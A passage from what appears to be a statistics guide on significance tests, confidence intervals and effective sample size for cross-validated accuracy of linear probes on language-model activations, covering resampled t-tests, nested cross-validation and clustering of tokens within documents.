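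With a less stable probe, the assumed value of r can be too high or too low. When different training sets lead to mistakes on different rows, testing the same row twice provides some new information. If the errors of two probes on a shared test row have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, r is roughly 0.05 instead of the assumed 0.10, and the corrected standard error is about 18% too large with ten splits.

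But training sets also overlap, and the approximation ignores this. Two random training sets of 900 rows have 810 rows in common on average. If those rows are unusually helpful, both probes will be more accurate than expected. Suppose that a tenth of σ₁ comes from differences in the probes' true accuracies, and that the true accuracies of two probes have a correlation of 0.9, equal to the share of training rows they have in common. Leaving aside the effect of rows that test one probe and train another, r is then

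0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The corrected standard error is now about 19% too small with ten splits and 27% too small with a hundred, so even modest training variation can outweigh the first effect.

Experiments by Eve and colleagues show how much the first effect depends on the learning method. They simulated a regression task, used 20% of the data for testing and measured how much repeated splits reduced the noise from testing. If errors depended only on the test row, 200 splits would reduce this noise as much as a test set 4.9 times as large, and no number of splits could exceed a factor of five. The measured factor was 4.8 for ridge regression (a penalised linear method), 4.9 for an ensemble of randomised decision trees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly drawn features.

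The approximation was therefore excellent for the linear method and poor for the neural network, whose mistakes changed from one training run to the next. However, Eve and colleagues subtracted each trained model's true error before measuring the noise, which removes the training variation that raises r. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether the corrected test rejects too rarely or too often for a neural-network probe. The figures do suggest that, at least for noise from testing, the formula's value for r is a better guess for linear probes than for neural-network probes.

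They also propose a way to estimate the first effect from the study's own data. For each pair of splits, the researcher computes the correlation between the two probes' losses on the rows that both splits test, then multiplies it by the test fraction. Eve and colleagues call the average over pairs the redundancy and use it to decide when to stop adding splits. A low value after three to five splits suggests that more are worthwhile. Using the redundancy as an estimate of r in the corrected test would be a mistake, because it too leaves out the variation from shared training data.

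### Using the correction on a single cross-validation run

Many researchers apply the correction to the K scores of one ordinary cross-validation run, with J = K and n2/n1 = 1/(K − 1). The derivation doesn't cover this case. In a K-fold run no row is tested twice, so if errors depended only on the test row, the fold scores would be independent. S²/K would then be an unbiased estimate of the variance, and the corrected standard error would be 45% too large with ten folds.

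In practice the fold probes share training data, so their scores may be correlated after all. We can work out how much correlation the correction allows for. On average, S²/K falls short of the true variance by γ. The correction adds S²/(K − 1), whose expected value is (V − γ)/(K − 1), where V is the variance of one fold score. This equals γ when

γ = V/K.

In a single run, the correction is exact if the correlation between two fold scores is 1/K. It overstates the variance if the correlation is lower and understates it if the correlation is higher.

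In the earlier example with σ² = 0.16 and ω = γ = 0.0001, the correlation between fold scores was about 0.06, below the 0.10 that the correction assumes. The true standard error was 0.0161, compared with 0.0126 from the ordinary formula and about 0.0184 from the corrected one. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations with outliers, γ contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did. With ten folds and a small ω, this implies a correlation of about 0.11, so the corrected estimate would have been close to the true value.

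The correction multiplies S², so it can still fail badly when all the fold scores move together. For example, leave-one-out cross-validation of the majority rule on a tied sample still gives a standard error of zero after the correction.

The case for applying the correction to a single run of K-fold cross-validation is practical. In the 1999 paper, Nadeau and Bengio mention K-fold cross-validation only when they point out that their test needs no computation beyond the usual estimates, and they don't derive the correction separately for it. Applying the correction to one run adds a safety margin of 45% to the standard error, which happens to match a plausible amount of correlation between folds.

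The theory fits repeated cross-validation much better. When the researcher reshuffles the rows and runs ten-fold cross-validation again, test sets from different repeats do overlap, by the same average amount as random test sets. If errors depend only on the test row, every repeat gives the same overall accuracy, with variance σ²/n. After ten repeats, the corrected formula gives an average variance estimate of 1.10σ²/n, so its standard error is about 5% too large. The ordinary formula gives an average of 0.09σ²/n, so its standard error is less than a third of the correct size.

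In either design, S² has to reflect the real differences between test sets. If the folds split individual documents, S² is distorted, and multiplying it by a larger factor doesn't reliably correct it.

### Type I error and power in simulations

Nadeau and Bengio checked the test on a letter-recognition data set with 20,000 examples. They drew 300 examples at random, applied several significance tests and repeated this 500 times. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour method, distorting the distance measure so that the second method did no better than the tree. For each test they measured the type I error, which is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, and the power, which is how often it rejects a false one. The nominal type I error was 10%.

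They compared the corrected test with the ordinary resampled t-test, a t-test on a single split and Dietterich's 5×2cv test. The last of these runs two-fold cross-validation five times. Each run i gives two differences between the learning methods, dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂, with mean d̄ᵢ, and the spread within a run is

sᵢ² = (dᵢ₁ − d̄ᵢ)² + (dᵢ₂ − d̄ᵢ)².

The test statistic is

t = d₁₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5),

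with five degrees of freedom. The two training sets within a run don't overlap, which removes one source of dependence. But the numerator is the difference from a single split, and the other nine differences serve only to estimate its variance.

Two-fold cross-validation trains on half of the data, so Nadeau and Bengio made every test in the comparison apply to training sets of 150 examples. For one version of the resampled tests, they used 15 splits, each with 150 training examples, 30 test examples and 120 examples left out.

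The ordinary resampled t-test had a type I error far above 10%, and the single-split t-test also rejected true null hypotheses too often. The corrected test and the 5×2cv test both had type I errors close to 10%. The formula predicts the resampled test's high error rate. With n2/n1 = 0.2 and 15 splits, the true variance is four times the ordinary estimate, which would produce about 39% false positives at the 10% level.

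The 5×2cv test had low power. The corrected test detected real differences more often, even when it left out 40% of the data. Nadeau and Bengio attribute this to its averaging 15 splits rather than relying on one. With the more usual nine-to-one ratio of training to test data, the corrected test's type I error was close to the nominal level or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

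These results are encouraging, but they come from one data set and two learning methods, with small samples of independent examples. A probe trained on thousands of activations per row can vary much more with its training set than a nearest-neighbour rule that uses a small number of measurements per letter.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a second estimator for researchers who would rather err on the side of caution. The researcher divides her data at random into two halves and carries out the whole resampling procedure separately on each. The halves share no rows, so the two results are independent, and half of their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance. She repeats this with M different divisions and averages:

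(1/2M) Σ (μ̂ₘ − μ̂ₘᶜ)²,

where μ̂ₘ and μ̂ₘᶜ are the results from the two halves of division m.

With 1,000 rows and test sets of 100, each half has only 400 rows for training, so the estimate is unbiased for probes trained on 400 rows but not for those trained on 900. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this estimate because it uses less than half of the data for training, as does the estimator of Fuchs and colleagues. Nadeau and Bengio conjecture that scores usually vary less as training sets grow. If so, the estimate is too large for 900 rows and the resulting test is conservative.

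They call this test the conservative Z. In their simulations, its type I error stayed close to or below the nominal level, and with the usual nine-to-one ratio it had about the same power as the corrected test. They found that M between 5 and 10 was enough. With ten splits and M = 10, the test requires training 200 extra probes, which takes little compute for linear probes on stored activations. The method makes no assumption about r, so it is a useful check on the corrected test when a probe seems unstable.

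### Replicability and low power

Two researchers can apply the same test to the same data and reach different conclusions because they split the rows differently. In *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argued that the quality of a test depends on its replicability as well as its type I error and power. A test has low replicability, in their sense, if its outcome depends strongly on the random partition. They measured the replicability of several popular tests using standard learning algorithms and benchmark data sets. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Bouckaert and Frank found the 5×2cv test unsatisfactory and chose the corrected resampled t-test. This may be because the numerator of the 5×2cv statistic changes with the first split.

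Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating replicability of classifier learning experiments*, found that replicability depends on how researchers draw the splits as well as on which test they choose. Sign tests, which count only how often one method beats the other, did poorly. A t-test combined with a scheme he calls sorted runs sampling did best overall on type I error, power and replicability.

Bouckaert also objected in 2003 to the usual degrees of freedom, arguing that researchers should find the appropriate number empirically because the scores depend on one another. The corrected test uses 99 degrees of freedom for a hundred scores, although all the scores come from the same rows. Moving from 9 to 99 degrees of freedom only lowers the 5% threshold from 2.26 to 1.98, so the practical effect is limited, and an error in r can matter much more.

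More splits make the outcome more stable, but they do little for power once J is large. Eve and colleagues tested this with three image-recognition networks that classify tissue scans as cancerous or healthy. They used data sets of 30 to 800 images and determined which network was better by scoring the trained networks on a very large separate set. The networks truly differed in 14 comparisons, each of which was repeated 50 times with 20 splits. In nine of these comparisons, the corrected test never detected the difference. In the best two, its power was about 0.3.

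The average scores were far more informative than the test results. With the two largest data sets, the average over 20 splits placed the worst network below both of the others in every repetition. A non-significant result from the corrected test is therefore weak evidence that two probes are equally good or, for erasure, that an accuracy slightly above chance is only noise.

Eve and colleagues also compared each network with itself, using two separate groups of splits from the same data set. The corrected test found a difference in less than 3% of cases on average, and they conclude that it is calibrated but conservative. However, this check is too easy, because the ordinary t-test would also have been valid here. The scores from any two splits of the same data have the same covariance, so subtracting one group of scores from the other cancels the covariances and leaves uncorrelated differences.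 Comparing two different methods with equal accuracy would be a harder check, because each method may suit some data sets better than others, and the differences would then be correlated across splits.

The low power comes from the term n2/n1, which stays in the variance factor however large J becomes. Choosing smaller test sets doesn't get around it, because their scores vary more and S² rises. If errors depend only on the test row, the expected value of S² is σ²n1/(n × n2). As J grows, the corrected variance estimate therefore approaches

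(n2/n1) × σ²n1/(n × n2) = σ²/n,

which is the naive variance of n independent test errors. A researcher who accepts the approximation can get the same figure from the individual test errors of one cross-validation run, without any repeated splits.

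## Confidence intervals built from individual test errors

Computing the variance from all n test errors of one cross-validation run, instead of from the K fold scores, gives the naive standard error √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n). Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that this standard error is correct when the rows are independent, the sample is large and no single training row can change the probe much. A confidence interval built from it is then valid for the average accuracy of the K fold probes, but not necessarily for the expected accuracy of the training procedure.

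We again use 1,000 independent rows in ten folds, so each probe trains on n1 = 900 rows. The section on clustered standard errors extends the method to documents.

### The central limit theorem for cross-validation

Let R̄ be the average true error rate of the K fold probes. It depends on the training data, so it changes from study to study. The theorem states that for large n

√n (μ̂ − R̄) / √v

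approximately follows a standard normal distribution. To define v, take one row and average its test error over all the training sets that the researcher might have drawn. Some rows are hard for nearly every probe and others are easy, and v is the variance of these averages across rows. For a probe that hardly depends on its training set, v is close to σ², the variance of a single test error.

Bayle and colleagues give two estimates of v. One is the variance of all n test errors around μ̂, which for accuracy is μ̂(1 − μ̂). The other takes the variance within each fold and averages over the folds:

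(1/K) Σ (b/(b − 1)) μ̂ⱼ(1 − μ̂ⱼ),

where μ̂ⱼ is the error rate in fold j. The two gave nearly identical results in their experiments. At an accuracy of 0.80, the first gives a standard error of 0.0126 and a 95% interval from 0.775 to 0.825.

To check the coverage, Bayle and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 700 to 11,000 rows from large data sets. One task was to recognise Higgs bosons in particle-collision data. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared weights), the 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage even with 700 rows. Intervals from the corrected resampled t-test also had good coverage but were wider, and intervals from the ordinary resampled t-test missed the true value too often. These conditions were favourable because Bayle and colleagues chose strong penalties and the Higgs data have only 28 features.

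### How stability limits the dependence

Suppose that someone replaces one of the 900 training rows with a new one and retrains the probe. Its test error will change on some rows. Let Δ be the change on a randomly chosen new row, minus the average change over all rows. The loss stability of the probe is the expected value of Δ², so a small value means a stable probe. Subtracting the average is reasonable because a change that affects all rows equally shifts μ̂ and R̄ together. The theorem holds if

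n E[Δ²] / v

goes to zero as n grows. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, describes stability more loosely as the property that small changes to the training data leave a learning algorithm's output almost unchanged. He considers it a natural condition that reasonable methods often satisfy.

We can see where the condition comes from by splitting up the variance of μ̂ − R̄. For each row, take its test error minus the true error rate of the probe that classified it. These deviations have variance σ² − ω, where ω is the variance of a probe's true error rate over training sets. Within a fold they are uncorrelated, because the rows are independent once the probe is fixed. Let κ be the covariance between deviations in different folds. Then

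Var(μ̂ − R̄) = (σ² − ω)/n + (n − b)κ/n.

Any two rows i and j from different folds each help train the probe that tests the other. If we replaced either row with a fresh one in the other's training set, the covariance would be zero. Therefore κ is the expected product of the change in the result for i when we replace j and the change in the result for j when we replace i. This expectation is at most E[Δ²]. If n E[Δ²] is small compared with σ², the term with κ is negligible and the naive variance is nearly right.

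### Why the impossibility theorem still stands

Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem concerns θ, the variance of μ̂ around the fixed expected error rate μ. Bayle and colleagues estimate the variance of μ̂ around R̄, which varies with the training data. In the earlier example with σ² = 0.16 and ω = γ = 0.0001, θ was 0.0002599. If κ is negligible, the variance around R̄ is only (0.16 − 0.0001)/1,000 = 0.0001599. The other 0.0001 comes from the variance of R̄ and its covariance with the deviations. An interval with a standard error of 0.0126 therefore covers the average accuracy of the fold probes about 95% of the time, but covers the expected accuracy of the procedure about 88% of the time.

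The impossibility theorem also concerns a different guarantee, exact unbiasedness in finite samples. Bayle and colleagues show only that, for stable methods, the ratio of their estimate to v approaches 1 as the sample grows, and they don't establish how large the sample must be. Bounds that hold at any sample size exist, but they tend to be too wide to be useful. When Bayle and colleagues computed one for ridge regression, the narrowest interval it gave was 91 times as wide as their own widest interval.

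For methods with random seeds, the theorem treats the seed as fixed, so the interval leaves out seed variance.

### Which accuracy cross-validation tracks

Cross-validated accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the final probe trained on all 1,000 rows. Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary least squares with normal noise and fixed features, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the final model's true error. The true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, and in this model coefficients and residuals are independent. Cross-validating a second data set with the same features and new labels would therefore be just as informative about the final model's true error.

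The cross-validated error is thus a better estimate of the average error over many training sets than of the final model's error. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validated error and the final model's error, but the estimate was still slightly closer to the average. Regularisation also made the cross-validated error track the final model's error, but weakly. The distinction matters most when the number of features is comparable to the number of rows. If the number of features is fixed, the differences between these errors become negligible relative to the sampling error as the sample grows.

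If the final probe's accuracy in our example is uncorrelated with the estimate, as in the least-squares result, its variance of 0.0001 adds to θ. The standard error for the final probe's accuracy is then 0.0190, compared with 0.0161 for the expected accuracy of the procedure and 0.0126 for the average accuracy of the fold probes. The cross-validated score therefore estimates the fold probes' average accuracy most precisely and the final probe's accuracy least precisely.

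A claim about whether a layer encodes a concept requires an estimate of the probe's expected accuracy. A central limit theorem by Austern and Zhou (2020) applies to this quantity, but according to Bates and colleagues, estimating the standard error requires repeated leave-one-out cross-validation on half-sized data sets, which takes too much computation for most methods.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, studied when the naive interval also covers the final model's performance. For smooth losses, the fitted model must approach its large-sample limit faster than n^(−1/4). Linear models with an L2 penalty and a fixed number of features converge at the rate n^(−1/2), which is fast enough. For slower methods, training on fewer rows biases K-fold cross-validation by more than the interval allows for.

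The same theory implies that, for such linear models, scoring the model on its own training data gives an equally valid interval. But an unpenalised linear probe with 4,096 activations can fit almost any labelling of 900 rows perfectly, so its training accuracy would be 1.00 even if the labels were random. The theory's guarantees assume a fixed number of features and unlimited data, so they do not apply to such a probe.

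### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues developed nested cross-validation for samples in which the naive interval fails. It measures directly how far a cross-validated estimate tends to be from the true error of the final model. With ten folds and 1,000 rows, it works as follows:

1. Assign the rows to ten folds at random and set one fold aside.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 900 rows, training each probe on 800 of them. Record the average test error, ē_in.
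3. Train one probe on all 900 rows and test it on the fold set aside in step 1. Record its average error, ē_out, and the variance of its 100 test errors divided by 100.
4. Record the squared gap (ē_in − ē_out)².
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with each fold set aside in turn, then reshuffle the rows and start again. Bates and colleagues used 200 reshuffles.
6. Average the squared gaps and subtract the average of the variances from step 3.

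The subtraction is necessary because ē_out is itself a noisy measurement. Let e* be the true error of the probe trained in step 3. The rows set aside are independent of the other 900, so the noise in ē_out averages zero whatever the value of ē_in. Therefore

E[(ē_in − e*)²] = E[(ē_in − ē_out)²] − E[(ē_out − e*)²].

The left side is the mean squared error that the researcher wants, and she can estimate both terms on the right. Suppose the squared gaps average 0.00189 and the variances average 0.00160. The difference, 0.00029, applies to nine-fold cross-validation on 900 rows, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by (K − 1)/K = 0.9 to approximate the value for the full data set. The result, 0.00026, gives a standard error of 0.0162, compared with 0.0126 from the naive formula. The estimate takes many reshuffles to stabilize because it is a small difference between two larger averages. The method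 also keeps the standard error between the naive one and √K times the naive one, to rule out implausible values.

The centre of the interval also needs adjusting, because the inner probes train on only 800 rows. Bates and colleagues assume that the expected error is a constant plus a term proportional to 1/n. They estimate the bias as (1 + (K − 2)/K) times the difference between the average inner error and the ordinary cross-validated error. If these errors are 0.202 and 0.200, the estimated bias is 0.0036, and subtracting it from 0.202 puts the centre at 0.198.

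The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this estimate, since the method uses more than one cross-validation run and estimates a different quantity. Before rescaling, the estimate is exactly unbiased for the mean squared error of the smaller problem, measured relative to the final model. Bates and colleagues chose this target because they had no similar identity for the expected error of the procedure.

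This procedure requires much more computation than ordinary cross-validation. Each inner probe leaves out two of the 10 folds, and there are 45 pairs of folds, so one reshuffle requires 45 inner probes and 10 outer ones. Two hundred reshuffles require 11,000 probes, instead of 10. That is manageable for small linear probes on stored activations. Bates and colleagues report about 10 seconds on a personal computer for their example with 90 rows and 1,000 features. If each probe took a minute to train, the procedure would take more than a week on one processor.

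The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the expected error of the procedure in the classification experiments. Correct intervals would miss it 10% of the time.

| Data | Naive interval misses | Nested interval misses | Nested width ÷ naive width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rows, 20 features, best possible error 33% | 17% | 7% | 1.23 |
| 100 rows, 20 features, best possible error 23% | 12% | 5% | 1.47 |
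| 90 rows, 1,000 features | 30% | 14% | 1.53 |
| 200 rows, 1,000 features | 22% | 10% | 1.66 |
| 90 rows, 1,000 correlated features | 31% | 16% | 1.80 |
| 100 rows of real crop data, 174 features | 17% | 12% | 1.52 |

Nested cross-validation helped in every case, although its intervals still missed too often with 90 rows and 1,000 features. The number of folds had little effect on how often the naive interval missed. In a linear regression with ten rows per feature, the naive interval still missed about 50% more often than it should. Bates and colleagues expect it to do better with more rows per feature and stronger regularisation, but they leave open exactly when it becomes safe to use.

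### When a regularised linear probe is stable

An L2 penalty limits how much one training row can matter. Suppose that a logistic probe minimises its average training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and that no activation vector is longer than B. Replacing one row changes the slope of this objective by at most 2B/n1 at any point. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so the lowest point moves by at most 2B/(λn1). For any new row, the probe's raw output therefore changes by at most

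2B²/(λn1).

The square of this bound shrinks like 1/n², which is fast enough to meet the stability condition with logistic loss and a fixed λ. Bayle and colleagues cite the general version of this result, for strongly convex training objectives whose losses have bounded slope. They also list nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and stochastic gradient descent among the methods with known stability guarantees.

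The number of activations affects the bound through B. If a layer has 4,096 activations, each scaled to have variance 1, then B² is at least about 4,096. With 900 training rows, the bound is then at least about 9.1/λ, so guaranteeing that the raw output changes by less than 0.1 would take a penalty of at least about 91. This is a worst case, and most rows have far less influence. Some software adds the penalty to the sum of the losses instead of their average. If the penalty setting in such software is held fixed, λ is proportional to 1/n1 and the bound does not shrink as the data grow.

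Accuracy is harder to handle than the logistic loss because a test error jumps from 0 to 1 at the probe's decision boundary. Replacing one training row typically moves the boundary by an amount proportional to 1/n, which changes the predictions for a similarly small share of new rows, also proportional to 1/n. As a result, n E[Δ²] does not go to zero, and the stability condition narrowly fails. But for a fixed number of folds, Bayle and colleagues prove the theorem under a weaker condition, which requires probes trained on different samples to make nearly the same errors once the samples are large. A linear probe with a fixed number of activations meets this condition when its weights on those activations converge to values that are not all zero.

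A layer often has more activation dimensions than there are independent training examples. With 200 documents, each probe has only 180 such examples, while the layer may have thousands of dimensions. Without a penalty, many weight vectors may fit the training labels perfectly, and a small change in the data can lead to a very different one. Bates and colleagues note that stability may fail in such settings. A strong L2 penalty makes the naive interval more credible, though it may also lower the accuracy. When the penalty is weak, nested cross-validation is safer.

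### A probe with nothing to learn

Even a strong penalty does not help when the activations contain no trace of the concept, as should be the case after successful erasure. The weights then reflect only noise, so probes trained on different samples do not become similar. Every row has the same test error of 0.5 when averaged over training sets, so v is zero and no probe can be stable relative to it.

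A calculation for a simple probe shows how much this matters. Suppose that the labels are random and balanced, and that the probe's weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. A logistic probe with a very strong L2 penalty gives nearly the same weights, apart from their scale. Rows i and j now affect each other symmetrically: if training on j helps to classify i correctly, then training on i helps to classify j correctly. With many activation dimensions, the probes' signed outputs for the two rows have a correlation of about 1/n1. The normal approximation turns this into a covariance between test errors of

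κ ≈ 1/(2πn1).

There are n − b = n1 rows outside each row's own fold, so the term (n − b)κ/n equals 1/(2πn). The variance of the cross-validated error is therefore about

(0.25 + 0.159)/n = 0.409/n,

while the naive formula gives 0.25/n. The true standard error is 28% larger than the naive one, and a larger sample does not remove the difference. A test at the 5% level would wrongly find a remaining trace of the concept about 13% of the time. The choice of target isn't to blame, because every probe has a true accuracy of exactly 0.50 here and all three targets coincide.

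### Comparing two probes

To compare two probes, the researcher subtracts one probe's test error from the other's on each row and uses the variance of the n differences. Suppose the probes have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.83 on the same 1,000 rows. Only the better probe is right on 60 rows, and only the other is right on 30. The differences have a variance of 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the standard error is 0.0094 and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.012 to 0.048.

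This interval requires the difference to be stable, which does not follow from the stability of each probe. Bayle, Janson and Mackey prove this in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2026) for soft thresholding and the Lasso, two regression methods that set small coefficients to zero. Soft thresholding fits a least-squares regression, moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/n, where λ is a penalty on the total loss, and sets it to zero if it would change sign. The Lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and behaves similarly.

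They compare a method with itself at two slightly different penalties, λ and λ + δ, where λ grows like √n and δ stays constant. As the sample grows, the two fitted models become almost identical, and v for the difference in their losses falls like 1/n². The stability condition compares the effect of one training row with v, so this effect has to shrink even faster for the condition to hold.

It doesn't shrink fast enough when some true coefficients are zero. The least-squares estimate of such a coefficient typically lies within a range of order 1/√n around zero, and the threshold λ/n lies in the same range. Replacing one row moves the estimate by about 1/n, so the chance that it crosses the threshold is of order 1/√n. A crossing changes the difference between the two fitted coefficients by up to δ/n. The average squared effect is therefore of order

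(1/√n) × (1/n²) = 1/n^2.5.

Multiplying by n and dividing by v gives √n, so the comparison becomes less stable as the sample grows. For a single method, v approaches a positive constant and the same ratio goes to zero.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey confirmed this in simulations with ten features, six of which had no effect, and samples of 100 to 100,000 rows. At the largest sample size, intervals for one Lasso model had almost exactly the intended coverage. Coverage for the difference between two Lasso models was far too low, even with the true value of v. The value of v estimated from the data was larger, but still too small to give the intended coverage.

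The problem doesn't affect every comparison. In the same kind of simulation, comparing two ridge regressions, which use an L2 penalty, was stable, and so was soft thresholding when no true coefficient was zero. The proofs cover regression with at least as many rows as features, so they don't directly apply to classification probes, but they are a reason to be careful with sparse probes, which use an absolute-value penalty to select a few activations. In the 2020 experiments by Bayle and colleagues, comparisons involving a weakly regularised neural network or a forest of deep trees also produced too many false positives, although the intervals for each of these methods alone remained accurate.

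A more cautious interval requires only that each probe be stable on its own. The researcher computes a 97.5% interval for each accuracy. Subtracting the upper end of the first probe's interval from the lower end of the second's gives the lower limit for the improvement, and subtracting the lower end of the first from the upper end of the second gives the upper limit. In large samples, the chance that either accuracy falls outside its interval is at most 5%, so the interval for the improvement has at least 95% coverage. In the example above, the two intervals run from 0.772 to 0.828 and from 0.803 to 0.857, which puts the improvement between −0.025 and 0.085. This range is about three times as wide as the paired interval and no longer excludes zero, because the method ignores that the two probes mostly fail on the same rows. Bayle, Janson and Mackey leave open whether a narrower interval is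 possible under the same assumption.

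## Effective sample size when tokens come from the same document

Intervals built from individual test errors assume that the rows are independent. The researcher met this assumption by taking one token from each of 1,000 documents, but in the running example she has 10,000 rows from 200 documents of 50 tokens each. A probe that misclassifies one token of a document is more likely to misclassify the others, so each further token adds less information than the first. With moderate correlation, the 10,000 rows give about as precise an estimate of the probe's accuracy as 1,700 independent rows would.

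### Intraclass correlation

Suppose a probe for positive sentiment is tested on a sarcastic review. If the network represents the review as praise, the probe will probably misclassify most of the review's tokens. An unfamiliar topic can have the same effect. Errors within a document also tend to occur together because a language model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it, so neighbouring activations contain much of the same information. If every token in a document has the same label, a probe biased towards "positive" will also misclassify long stretches of some negative documents.

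*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist whose utterances share a style of speech. A classifier may recognise a concept more easily in one therapist's style than in another's.

A simple model separates what the tokens of a document share from what they don't. Write the test error of token j in document i as

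eᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average error rate, aᵢ is the document effect and εᵢⱼ is the token effect. Both effects average zero, and token effects are uncorrelated with each other and with the document effects. If the effects have variances σₐ² and σ_ε², each test error has variance σ² = σₐ² + σ_ε². Two errors from the same document have only aᵢ in common, so their covariance is σₐ² and their correlation is

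ρ = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σ_ε²).

The intraclass correlation is 0 when documents don't differ in difficulty and 1 when the probe gets each document either entirely right or entirely wrong.

Since the errors are 0 or 1, μ + aᵢ is the probe's error rate on document i. At an accuracy of 0.80 and ρ = 0.1, σₐ² is 0.016 and the documents' error rates have a standard deviation of 0.126. The probe then classifies about 93% of tokens correctly in a document one standard deviation easier than average, and about 67% in one that is one standard deviation harder. Documents can easily differ this much. In simulations, Anglin gives each person's texts their own accuracy, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and describes this as moderate. These values also make ρ about 0.1.

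### The design effect

The variance of the average test error is again the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs, divided by n². The n pairs of a row with itself contribute σ² each. Every row has m − 1 partners in its own document, which gives n(m − 1) pairs with covariance ρσ². If documents are independent and we leave training variation aside, all other pairs contribute nothing. The variance is therefore

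(σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, a term from survey research, where interviewers often sample several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rows that would give the same variance.

In the running example, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 10,000 rows have an effective sample size of about 1,695. The standard error rises from 0.004 to 0.004 × √5.9 ≈ 0.0097, and the 95% interval for the accuracy before erasure widens from 0.792–0.808 to 0.781–0.819. The naive interval would contain the true value only about 58% of the time.

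*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports clustering of similar strength. It analyses 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, which were repeated across model versions and settings. The intraclass correlation by prompt is 0.171 and the design effect is 5.15, so the responses carry as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. The differences between model generations remained significant when tested with the prompt as the unit of analysis.

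The effective sample size matches the variance of the accuracy estimate but not the rest of its distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against using it in an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends modeling the clustering directly, for example with a beta-binomial, which gives each group its own error rate. For a probe, this matters mainly when accuracy is close to 1 and there are few errors.

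### More tokens or more documents

For D documents of m tokens, the effective sample size is

D / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

As m grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the effective sample size approaches D/ρ. With 200 documents and ρ = 0.1, it cannot exceed 2,000.

| Tokens per document | Rows | Effective sample size | Standard error at accuracy 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.0283 |
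| 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 0.0123 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1,695 | 0.0097 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1,835 | 0.0093 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1,965 | 0.0090 |

Going from 50 to 500 tokens per document takes ten times as many activations and reduces the standard error by 7%. Doubling the number of documents reduces it by 29%. If the researcher can store only 10,000 activations, taking ten tokens from each of 1,000 documents gives an effective sample size of 5,263, compared with 1,695 for 50 tokens from each of 200 documents. More tokens per document may still help train a better probe, but they hardly improve the estimate of its accuracy.

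The limit is only approximate, because ρ can change with m. When some pairs of tokens are more strongly correlated than others, the design effect depends on the average correlation over all pairs in a document. Neighbouring tokens are probably more strongly correlated than distant ones, so ten tokens spread across a document should give a larger effective sample size than ten consecutive ones. For the same reason, a value of ρ estimated from short passages may be too high for long ones.

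*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with stronger clustering, in which 600 rows in 30 groups with ρ = 0.60 have an effective sample size of about 48. Since researchers rarely know ρ precisely, the guide suggests treating the number of groups as the main measure of sample size. This is safe but can be very cautious. In the running example, it would give an effective sample size of 200 and nearly triple the standard error.

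Some evaluations have very few groups. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies why a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts to misbehave in general. In one part of the evaluation, a second language model judged 5,200 answers to only eight questions. Nadaf writes that treating the answers as independent would inflate the effective sample size by more than two orders of magnitude. This counts each question as a single unit and doesn't rely on an estimate of ρ. With 650 answers per question, the design effect is 1 + 649ρ, which exceeds 100 when ρ is above about 0.15. At ρ = 0.1 it would be about 66, and an interval that assumed independence would still be about eight times too narrow. The rows here are judged answers, but the same formula applies to probe predictions.

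Nadaf also points out that the mistake is hard to spot, because the estimate doesn't change and only its interval shrinks. The paper's own analysis includes an equivalence test, which is meant to show that an effect is negligible. The test required the whole 95% interval to lie within 0.4 standard deviations of zero. With 195 rows the interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, but those rows came from 75 distinct prompts. If rows from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.28 and the test would fail. Nadaf therefore keeps only the weaker conclusion that the data show no effect.

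*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set made by expanding nine sentences into many variants, with roughly a thousand rows for each independent unit. An interval based on rows would describe how the score might change with further variants of the same nine sentences, which isn't useful. The evaluation software therefore counts distinct sentences and doesn't report a score for any category with too few of them, which ruled out all 38 categories in this set.

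### Estimating ρ from the test errors

The researcher can estimate ρ by comparing the variation between documents with the variation within them. Let ēᵢ be the error rate in document i. For documents of equal size, the usual analysis of variance computes two mean squares:

MS_B = m Σ(ēᵢ − μ̂)² / (D − 1)

MS_W = m Σ ēᵢ(1 − ēᵢ) / (n − D)

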